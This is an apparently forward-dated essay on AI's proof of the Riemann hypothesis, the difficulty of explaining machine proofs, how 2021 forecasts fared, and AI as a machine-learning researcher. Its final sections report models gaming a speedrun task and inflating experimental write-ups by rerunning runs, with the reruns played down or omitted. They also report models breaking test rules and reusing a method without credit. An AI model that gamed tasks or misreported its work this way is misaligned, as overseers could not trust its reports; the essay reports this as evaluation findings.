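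The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. They value proofs because anyone can, in principle, check one without trusting anybody else. Mathematicians normally do get this from a proof, and most of them cannot get it from 17 million lines of code. But "empty" is too strong. De Toffoli and Duede themselves point out that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and a mathematician who relies on the classification of finite simple groups is already trusting many other people.

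### How long is the proof, really?

Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, a joke figure that many people repeated. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted the text was deliberately stretched, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. The first theorem in the long version began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

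The length of the Lean code is also a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is nearly as long, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, though number theorists had understood the argument since the 1990s. Much of a large archive is standard theory that Lean's library does not yet contain. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), the final argument for the Riemann hypothesis uses only 6.6% of the archive, and the rest builds the tools for it. But volunteers who tried deleting code that the theorem did not depend on could remove only about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled.

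Rewriting worked much better. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in two editions, one of about 300,000 lines meant for reading and one of about 76,000 lines meant to be short. Using the joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original, Jay estimates that the short edition would fill fewer than 1,300 ordinary pages. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because the short edition probably contains more mathematics per line.

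### What people can already explain

A summary of the proof appeared almost immediately. Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into 14 components and describes the whole in three steps. It concerns sums over primes, of which the simplest is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs over the whole numbers up to y, Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The sum gives each prime power a weight, and the other terms remove the size one would expect it to have.

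Each of the relevant zeros of the zeta function adds a wave to G, and if the zero has real part β, the height of the wave grows like yᵝ. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, every wave grows like √y. A zero with β = 0.6 would eventually stand out. At y = 10²⁰ the height of its wave would be about 10¹² times some constant, while √y is only 10¹⁰. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Number theory supplies an upper bound on combinations of such sums. For every small ε, they stay below y to the power 1/2 + 9ε throughout a stretch from Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such stretches as far out as one likes.
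2. Analysis shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would break this bound. An upper bound is enough because the waves go up as well as down.
3. The zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

An analytic number theorist can follow the last two steps, and Lean has checked them separately with the first as an assumption. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses the long chains of theta lifts and several other deep theories. People therefore have a summary of the proof but don't yet know why the bound holds. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

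This also makes it hard to judge how much insight the proof contains. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador compares Claude's approach to the chess computer Deep Blue's brute-force search and writes that, as far as anyone can tell yet, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. But the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of its "new ideas". The chain of √X lifts looks like an insight because it apparently made the problem tractable, though the evidence for that is mostly Alpöge's account. Other specialists will need to understand the first step before they can say whether the lifts were the key idea or one of hundreds of equally necessary ones.

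### Proofs that people could digest

Other AI proofs of the same period were much easier to understand. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about how much quantum computers can save when reading data. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the company's system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day.

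If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits after reading it T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T, with values between 0 and 1. The conjecture was that if such a polynomial varies a lot, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already shown that, if this was true, an ordinary computer could repeatedly read whichever unread bit had the most influence. Each reading would remove some of the uncertainty, so on most random inputs the answer would be nearly settled after a number of readings that is at most a fixed power of T. A quantum computer therefore could not manage with exponentially fewer readings on such inputs.

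The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has a Lean certificate, as does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Aaronson adds that human experts have gone through it and understood it. Evidently, people can understand a result that has an AI author and a formal proof. In October, an AI proved that no relevant zero of the zeta function has real part above 7/8. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had unpacked the proof. Mathematicians also shortened the unit distance disproof to a few pages, and others reused its main idea within weeks.

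People can sometimes work out a proof from the Lean code alone. Moradifam describes how GPT-5.2 Pro and another AI system, Aristotle, produced a Lean proof for one of Erdős's problems in early 2026, and Nat Sothanaphan then translated it into an ordinary mathematical argument. These proofs may have been easier to understand because they used less theory, or because their main ideas were closer to what experts already knew. People also tend to write about the proofs they managed to understand, so we can't infer much from a handful of successes about how many of the hundreds released in October would be as easy.

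### Mathematicians change what they reward

Many mathematicians had begun to see explanation as the bottleneck before the Riemann hypothesis was settled. On September 11, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

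The proxy used to work because anyone who solved a hard problem nearly always learned something that others could use. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes what normally has to happen after someone finds a proof: other people verify it, someone writes a clear account, specialists absorb it into their own work, and textbooks eventually present the result with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable. He calls the backlog that forms when AI speeds up only the early stages "proof indigestion".

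Theoretical computer scientists have already changed their rules in response. STOC, one of their main conferences, requires every submission for 2027 to come with a video of an author explaining the work. It also limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public with the authors' names, and allows authors and reviewers to use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous editions each attracted about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November.

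The video test is easy to give, but an author could probably pass it by rehearsing a script that a model wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a group of theory faculty has asked hiring committees to do something similar by considering at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and testing how well the candidate understands them.

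Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts how students at the California Institute of Technology changed the purpose of a "Mathathon" they were planning. The original plan was for 100 teams to spend 40 hours using AI to work on open problems, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic. An open letter against the event attracted thousands of signatures. Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov got the two sides talking, and Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested looking for new proofs of old results instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both ended their involvement while the plans were changing.

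Under the new format, teams get 40 hours to find a proof, and some then spend two months revising and writing it up with mentors. One candidate on the organisers' list is Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning roughly that it can be built from very simple pieces. The proof is more than 250 pages long and fills the entire Fall 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. Mathematicians have relied on the theorem for over sixty years, so proofs that are correct, important and very hard to read existed long before AI.

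### Can models do the explaining?

Explanation might be slow only because people have been doing it, and models can write explanations as well as proofs. The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this, because AI systems helped produce nearly all the early accounts of the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the zeta function case, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. McBurnett also lists Rubinstein's later outline of the rewritten proof and an account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, drafted with Claude.

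| Version | Date (2026) | Length | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean archive | November 20 | About 17 million lines | Comments, in all but one file |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | November 22 | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses on which the main bound rests |
| Rewritten Lean proof, readable edition | November 25 | About 300,000 lines | An account in ordinary mathematical prose |
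| Adriazola's account | By November 30 | 73 pages | Proofs of some steps, which it identifies |
| Rubinstein's outline of the rewritten proof | By November 30 | 45 pages | The details |

This is fast compared with the Poincaré conjecture, where other mathematicians took about three years to publish complete accounts of the proof Grigori Perelman posted in 2002 and 2003. But none of the short versions here is both complete and readable. The first of Naskręcki's steps would follow from the 13 hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide, so the guide stops just where people most need an explanation. Shortening a proof also doesn't necessarily explain it. The edition of the Lean proof that Sernau's team wrote for readers is about four times as long as the one they wrote to be short.

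Tao calls the record of AI-written mathematics on exposition "decidedly mixed". The grammar is nearly flawless, but the writing often explains trivial points at length and new ideas too briefly, or even obscures the new ideas. Tao also thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down, but polishing can remove them.

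Models do better on shorter proofs. In FirstProof's second round, referees judged exposition as well as correctness, and for most problems they passed at least one AI answer with minor revisions at most. Models are also good at explaining established ideas. In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 build an interactive introduction to the zeta function, which briefly and clearly explains why a sum over all whole numbers equals a product over the primes. But the model could draw on many explanations that people had already written.

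Fluent writing can also hide the lack of a proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page manuscript on the same problem, written without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself said it was far from ready. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary prose, that step had looked like progress. An AI-written explanation could go wrong in the same way even if the theorem had a Lean certificate, because the certificate covers only the code.

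The objection is therefore partly right. Models have made drafting explanations much faster, and nothing in the evidence suggests that they can't write good ones. But a reader has to test whether an explanation works, and people's reading has not sped up nearly as much. Jack Thorne, a number theorist, gave a talk about the proof in Cambridge, and the lecture theatre was packed, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Many people still wanted an expert's account, even though several AI-written ones were available.

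### Can discovery continue without understanding?

Explanation is a bottleneck for discovery only if new proofs depend on people understanding earlier ones. Suppose machines prove 100 theorems a month and people can understand 10. After a year, people have 1,080 theorems left to understand. If machines can use those theorems in new proofs anyway, explanation limits human knowledge but not the rate of discovery.

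Mathematicians have long used results in this way. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, points out that they spent a century proving theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". The new proof removed that condition from all of them at once, and nobody had to know why the hypothesis holds. The company Axiom extended the method within ten days, probably before anyone had fully understood the original argument. The extension covers a further version of the hypothesis for whole families of number fields, though McBurnett notes that it still depends on three published theorems.

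Tao replies that AI's success in mathematics depends on models having learned from theories that people spent centuries digesting. This is true of today's models, but it does not show that future ones will need people to do the digesting. Claude helped reduce 17 million lines to 300,000, and later systems can learn from the shorter version whether or not anyone reads it.

But that example also suggests that machines benefit from better proofs. Compiling the original archive took 21 hours on a powerful server, by Jay's account, while the rewritten proof takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine. A proof that isolates its main idea should also be easier for a program to extend. Still, the best form for a model might mean nothing to a person. Pagel suspects that the archive contains new links between areas of mathematics but says that nobody knows where they are. A program that could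 use those links but not identify them would speed up discovery without helping people understand the mathematics.

The best evidence that human understanding still speeds up discovery comes from the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had studied an earlier AI-written argument from OpenAI and immediately recognised it as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. Claude later compiled a timeline of the project, which begins with a determinant of Stepanov's type on October 6, the day of OpenAI's big release. Alpöge had the proof about six weeks later. So Alpöge understood one machine's argument well enough to see what was missing, and then steered another machine towards supplying it. Claude might have made the same connection if someone had just asked it to prove the hypothesis, and the evidence is one participant's account of one project. But explanation was part of the discovery here, and the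 proof would probably have taken longer if Alpöge had found OpenAI's argument unreadable.

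## How the expectations of 2021 turned out

Alpöge and Claude released their proof of the Riemann hypothesis eleven days short of five years after Davies and colleagues published the knot theorem. Most of what people wrote about AI and mathematics in December 2021 was about what one method could do and made no dated predictions, so the fair way to judge it is by how that method fared. Surveys and personal forecasts from around the same time made dated claims about the whole field, so events can contradict them much more directly.

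### Remarks about the method

Davies and colleagues thought that earlier conjecture-making programs had either produced useful conjectures by methods that did not carry over to other areas, or used general methods that had not yet found anything valuable. They gave their networks the modest role of guiding mathematicians' intuition instead of generating conjectures directly, and believed that many areas could benefit. This expectation has held up reasonably well. The murmurations of elliptic curves came out of similar experiments a year later, and specialists worked with the hypercube decomposition for years.

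They also claimed, more broadly, that the role of AI in assisting intuition is "far more natural" in mathematics than in the board game Go, because mathematics is more cooperative. This argument was weak even in 2021. Cooperation explains why mathematicians would welcome help, but it doesn't limit what a machine could do without them. Some still defend the claim as a preference. Three weeks after OpenAI announced the unit distance disproof, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, argued that AI augments human creativity in these fields and does not displace it.

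The mathematicians on the project were enthusiastic but fairly careful. In *AI can partner up with human intuition to make new discoveries*, Mihai quotes András Juhász as saying that the method should work in areas with a large amount of data, or with objects too large to study by classical methods, and only "when guided by mathematical intuition". This accurately describes both 2021 results. Geordie Williamson went a little further in a commentary for The Conversation, which The Next Web also ran as *Human intuition and machine reasoning* (2021). Williamson wrote that "the model was providing intuition", and hoped that AI would add another dimension to intelligence, though it is hard to see what could have disproved this hope. Christian Stump's commentary in *Nature* was titled *Artificial intelligence aids intuition in mathematical discovery*, which also presents AI as an assistant.

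The Next Web's *Sure, DeepMind’s AI is impressive, but can it guide human intuition?* (2021) quotes Adam Wagner, a mathematician who had used machine learning in his own work, as saying that without such a tool a mathematician might waste weeks or months on a statement that turns out to be false. He added that it was unclear how broad the impact would be. The knot project only partly supports his point about wasted time, because the network narrowed the search but did not reveal that the team's first conjecture was false. AI now helps far more directly by finding counterexamples to false statements, though language models do most of this.

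Davis, whose audit of the knot project gave the network very little credit, called the larger significance of the work uncertain. Davis counted one quite impressive example and one much less impressive one, and warned that AI has a history of one-off successes that nobody could match on a second task. The method proved to be more than a one-off but never became a standard part of mathematical research, so uncertainty was the right attitude. Davis deserves no credit or blame for how the field developed, because the review made no prediction about it.

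Davis collected several headlines about the 2021 work, including IFLScience's "Researchers create AI that can create brand new math theorems". ScienceAlert's article added suggesting and proving theorems to the list of things AI could do. The University of Sydney's own release, *Maths researchers hail breakthrough in applications of artificial intelligence* (2021), was milder. The IFLScience headline was false because the AI in 2021 had neither stated nor proved a theorem, though it would be a fair summary of 2026.

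### What AI researchers forecast

Vague forecasts about AI and mathematics are easy to defend afterwards. Tao uses a template to show what they leave out: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. The more precisely a forecast specifies each "some", the easier it is to test.

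The best-known surveys do fairly well by this standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. One milestone was for AI to prove theorems good enough for the leading mathematics journals, as a matter of routine and without human help, and to come up with those theorems itself. The combined forecast of the 31 people who got this question gave the milestone a 50% chance within 43.4 years, or by about 2060. Another milestone was to do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates. The combined forecast gave that a 50% chance within 33.8 years, or by about 2050.

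Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, put nearly the same questions to a similar group in late 2019. Those asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of each milestone gave median answers of 20 years for publishable theorems (about 2039) and 12.5 years for the Putnam (about 2032). This way of asking tends to produce earlier dates than asking for the probability within a fixed number of years, so these figures probably overstate the group's optimism. Even so, the shortest of the 20 answers about theorems was eight years, or late 2027.

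For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and collected around 250 estimates for each task. They report forecasts of 22 years for publishable theorems (about 2045) and 27 years for long-standing unsolved problems such as a Millennium Prize problem (about 2050).

The Putnam forecasts were much too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. This came between nine and ten years after the 2016 survey, whose respondents had expected it to take 34 years, and about six years after the 2019 survey, whose respondents had expected 12 or 13.

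The forecast about unsolved problems was off by even more. It gave a date of 2050, 27 years away, but the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved after three. A mathematician steered that proof, which might matter if the question had required autonomy, but this hardly seems enough to justify the 2050 date.

The question about publishable theorems is harder to settle. Some of the theorems in OpenAI's October release were surely good enough for leading journals, but people had chosen all the questions. AI has also both stated and proved theorems, such as the lower bound for flipclasses, though nothing suggests that it routinely does this at the level of a top journal. The answer also depends on the definition of success. In both of their surveys, Grace and colleagues asked when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that a leading lab could reach it within a year if it chose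 to, which outsiders can hardly check. Zhang and colleagues asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. The milestone has not been met by this stricter standard, although AI proved theorems of this quality long before most respondents expected it to both state and prove them.

Even a weaker version of the question is hard to settle. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer it concluded that the prediction had failed, but after a closer look it found the case ambiguous.

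A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 allows for an earlier date, so one early success would prove little. Several early successes suggest that the forecasts shared an error, but no such pattern was visible at the time. Zhang and colleagues checked how many of the 2016 milestones had been reached by January 2022. The forecasts implied about four, but only two had been reached. If anything, the experts looked slightly too optimistic, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

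The survey results were also reason to doubt the forecasts. When Zhang and colleagues analysed both surveys in the same way, the predicted date for the Putnam had moved 29 years closer in three years, despite the stricter definition of success. A forecast that changes so much must have had little basis. Even AI researchers could misjudge work that was nearly finished: the 2019 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would beat professional testers on all Atari games by 2024, and DeepMind published a system that beat the human benchmark five or six months after the survey.

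### The Olympiad and Szegedy's date

The International Mathematical Olympiad was a cleaner test for forecasters because it sets six new problems every year and marks them publicly. In the winter of 2021–22, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, estimated the probability that AI would earn a gold medal at one of the Olympiads up to 2025. Christiano's estimate was about 8% and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those Olympiads.

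In July 2025, at the last of those Olympiads, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Neither solved the sixth, which was the hardest. Both forecasters had thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability, so the result is weak evidence about who understood AI better.

People with far more information were still unsure shortly before the 2025 Olympiad. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote then that language models had "a ways to go" to catch up with AlphaProof, DeepMind's 2024 system, at writing proofs. It thought a gold medal would mean that language models had probably closed some of the gap.

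Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, was the outlier. In 2019 he predicted that within a decade a computer system would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems, and in 2022 he moved the date up to 2026. He proposed that a system would learn to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language such as Lean and use the growing supply of checked mathematics to train itself to reason.

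Szegedy's date has held up very well. In July 2026 Alpöge announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, then 87 years old. The conjecture held that a map built from polynomials can be undone if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches volumes near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. The counterexample's determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be undone (Fortune, 2026). Kevin Buzzard connected the result to the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had warned about. Whether AI now exceeds the best mathematicians at solving problems depends on the problem, since OpenAI's model failed on about 90% of its list in October, but no mathematician has solved hundreds of open problems across so many fields.

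He was only partly right about the route. AlphaProof learned in roughly this way, and AI can now translate very large proofs into Lean. But the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture reasoned in ordinary language, and many of the October results were formally checked only after they were found.

### The comparison

| Who | What they expected | What happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
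| Davies and colleagues | Networks would guide intuition in many areas, and assistance was AI's natural role | Pattern-finding networks helped with several more results, while language models proved famous conjectures | True of the method, false of the field |
| Davies and colleagues | The hypercube conjecture was a promising way to settle combinatorial invariance | Mathematicians proved it for lower intervals, and an OpenAI model proved invariance itself | Not yet decided |
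| Juhász | The method would find provable conjectures where data is plentiful | It did, with experts choosing the data | True of the method |
| Williamson | AI would add another dimension to intelligence | Mathematicians use AI in many ways | Too vague to test |
| Wagner | The tool would save time on false statements, with unclear breadth | AI often finds counterexamples, mostly by other means | Right about the benefit, which came largely from other tools |
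| Davis | Wider significance was uncertain, and the success might be a one-off | Others reused the method, but it did not become standard | Right to be unsure |
| IFLScience and ScienceAlert | AI could already create or prove theorems | It can now | False when written |
| AI researchers, 2016 and 2019 | Putnam: about 2050, then about 2032 | A model beat the best student's score in 2025 | Much too late |
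| AI researchers, 2016 and 2019 | Publishable theorems, including choosing them: about 2060, then about 2039 | AI proves such theorems, but people choose nearly all of them | Not yet decided; the proving half came early |
| AI researchers, 2023 | A problem like the Millennium Prize problems: about 2050 | Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis | Much too late |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | Olympiad gold by 2025: about 8%, and at least 16% | Two models reached gold in 2025 | Both low, Yudkowsky's less so |
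| Szegedy | AI would match the best mathematicians at solving problems by 2029, later 2026 | AI solved famous problems in many fields | Largely right |

Szegedy stands out partly because he made a strong claim that came true. A table like this would also show failed forecasts if it included everyone who predicted machine mathematicians by 1970 or 2000. One good forecast is some evidence of judgement, but it is weaker evidence when people pick out the forecaster after the forecast has come true.

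### A different kind of system

The systems of 2026 came from a different line of work than the 2021 method. The knot network learned one function from a dataset that people had built for one question, and it could not answer any other. The later systems started as language models, which learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text and so learn much of the mathematical literature. Their developers then gave them problems with checkable answers, let them write long chains of reasoning, and adjusted them to make successful chains more likely. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

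Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in 2023 leading models struggled with arithmetic, in 2025 they were close to the best school students in competitions, and in 2026 they solved open problems on their own. By then, specialised mathematical systems were not essential. On July 10, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture. This 50-year-old conjecture says that if a network of points and lines stays connected when any one line is removed, some collection of closed loops in it uses every line exactly twice. The Algorithmic Bridge recounts that the prompt told the model to spend at least eight hours before giving up, and that it returned a proof after one hour.

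The unit distance conjecture shows how little the two kinds of system have in common. Davies and colleagues warned that their method works only if a pattern shows up in examples small enough to calculate. Sawin's version of the counterexample beats the conjectured growth by a factor of about n^0.014, ignoring constants. This factor does not reach 2 until n is around 3 × 10²¹. No dataset of point arrangements that anyone could build would show the difference, so a pattern-finding network's output would have supported Erdős's conjecture. A language model could find the counterexample because it reasoned about number fields instead of looking for a pattern in data.

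### What a careful reader could have concluded in 2021

The method used in the 2021 project left the proof to people, and the common mistake was to conclude that AI in general does the same. Nobody on the project had asked a network to prove anything, so the project offered no evidence about how hard that would be.

There is reason to expect other methods to share some of the limits of the 2021 work. For example, any method that learns from calculated examples will miss a pattern that the examples do not contain. But the need for a large new dataset for each question was a limit of supervised learning, and a system that learns from existing literature could avoid it.

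Learning that one approach to automated proof will fail may only slightly change the outlook for the whole field. As an invented example, suppose that in 2021 there were five independent approaches, each with a 10% chance of working within five years. The chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If someone then showed that one of the five could never work, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

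The evidence from language models was mixed. In 2020 an OpenAI model called GPT-f found short formal proofs that the maintainers of a mathematical library accepted. But in 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, and the best models they tried solved only about 7%. They concluded that it would be impractical to reach strong mathematical reasoning just by making models larger. In August 2021 professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% by June 2022. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, reached 50% that month.

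The evidence available in December 2021 could not have shown that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis within five years, so it would be unfair to blame anyone for missing it. People also missed it later, with much better evidence. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Castelvecchi (2026) that only a year earlier people had thought a fundamental obstruction might stop language models from ever going beyond their training data. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), the organisers of a survey of young mathematicians write that models were improving at proof faster than most of them had been prepared for. While they were preparing to send out the survey, someone announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems.

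A reader in 2021 could have said with some confidence that networks like these would help experts who had plenty of data and a good question, and that the experts would still have to find the concept and the proof. The evidence supported a very wide range of dates for when some other system might write proofs. The 20 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues asked in 2019 had named dates from eight to 200 years away. Their median was a poor guide, but their disagreement fairly reflected how little anyone knew.

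## How far the evidence carries to other sciences

AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics turned out to be decades too late, so it is tempting to expect the same surprise in physics, biology and the rest of science. Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI now does things in mathematics that people thought required insight.
2. Other sciences require the same kind of insight.
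3. So AI can automate the insight in other sciences too.

The first premise is true, but with a limit. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture contained a real insight, but people had chosen the question, as they have for nearly all of AI's mathematical results. The second premise is only partly true. Scientists in every field need insight, but experimenters also have to guess, as mathematicians seldom do, whether a strange measurement is a discovery or an instrument fault, and which experiment would separate two explanations that both fit the data.

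Even if both premises were completely true, the conclusion would also require that whatever made insight achievable for AI in mathematics is available in other sciences. An AI system that learned from feedback on every attempt may not improve much in a field where that feedback is missing.

### What mathematics offers a machine

Exact checking by computer mainly helps with proving, because a system can try many arguments and discard the wrong ones. It also helps with stating conjectures, since a program can often confirm a counterexample in seconds. Developers can use the same checks to train models.

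Mathematicians can also generate examples without doing experiments, which helps them find a pattern and test a first conjecture. The 2021 method needed large datasets, and the knot theorists could compute theirs. A few laboratory sciences have comparable datasets. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. In fields without such a collection, researchers have to spend years making one.

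Finally, mathematics has thousands of open problems that people have already stated precisely. For these, the first stage and often the third are finished before the machine starts. Other sciences have famous open problems too, but "What causes Alzheimer's disease?" doesn't specify what would count as an answer.

| Feature | Stages it helps | Machine-learning research | Theoretical physics | Laboratory sciences |
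|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, cheap checks | Proving, rejecting false conjectures | Partly, because scores are easy to get but noisy | Often within an accepted theory, but not for a new one | Rarely |
| Examples without experiments | Finding patterns, stating conjectures | Experiments run on computers but use expensive chips | Often, by calculation | Only where large datasets exist |
| Problems already stated | Choosing a question, stating a conjecture | Mostly for standard benchmarks | Many | Often only loosely |

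None of these features does much for explanation, which has been slow in mathematics as well.

### Models as machine-learning researchers

Machine learning is a sensible place to test the argument, since its experiments run on computers and AI companies badly want to automate it. Models do well when someone defines the task exactly. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a network to 94% accuracy on a standard set of small pictures as quickly as possible, using one graphics processor. Claude Fable 5 beat the best existing time by 7.6%, though it also gamed the task.

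Better models also help people with such tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody in the pilot worked without an AI assistant, so the result measures only the difference between these two.

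Inventing a method is much harder than tuning one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built around SDPO, a training technique people recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 GPU hours each and no internet access, and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared the gains from their methods with SDPO's.

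On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure drops to 15% after adjusting for this and excluding gains that broke the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 is 2%, and Owen and Bye say its technique failed to improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 from run to run. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, which looks like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out.

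Repeated attempts at a proof don't have this problem, because a correct proof is still correct after a thousand failures. In an experimental science, the persistence that works well in mathematics can produce false results, and a person has to look for them. Here the researchers had to check every submission, which used up much of the time AI was supposed to save.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of SDPO, but neither matched the original paper's results. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging the source, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad experiments. So knowing the idea was not enough for these models to make it work as well as its inventors did.

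The test has only one target, a published success. Other researchers presumably spent similar resources on ideas that failed and never wrote them up. The test shows that these models could not match SDPO, but without knowing how often a good human team would match it from the same starting point, we can't conclude that the models did worse than a typical researcher.

### Questions without a score

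In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a fixed score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's input has shifted away from the data it usually receives. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

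They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing servers, with almost no technical help from people. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems came later, when the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after the tests failed, and settled for weaker claims. In the second project, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist.

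Such failures may be only weak evidence that a method doesn't work. Suppose a method has a real effect of half a standard deviation, and a researcher compares ten cases with it to ten cases without it. A standard statistical test will detect the effect only about 18% of the time. If six methods each had an effect this large and were tested this way, all six tests would miss it about 30% of the time. A failed proof attempt can mislead in a similar way, but it rarely looks like a refutation. Because a failed experiment does look like one, a researcher needs judgement about when to distrust it.

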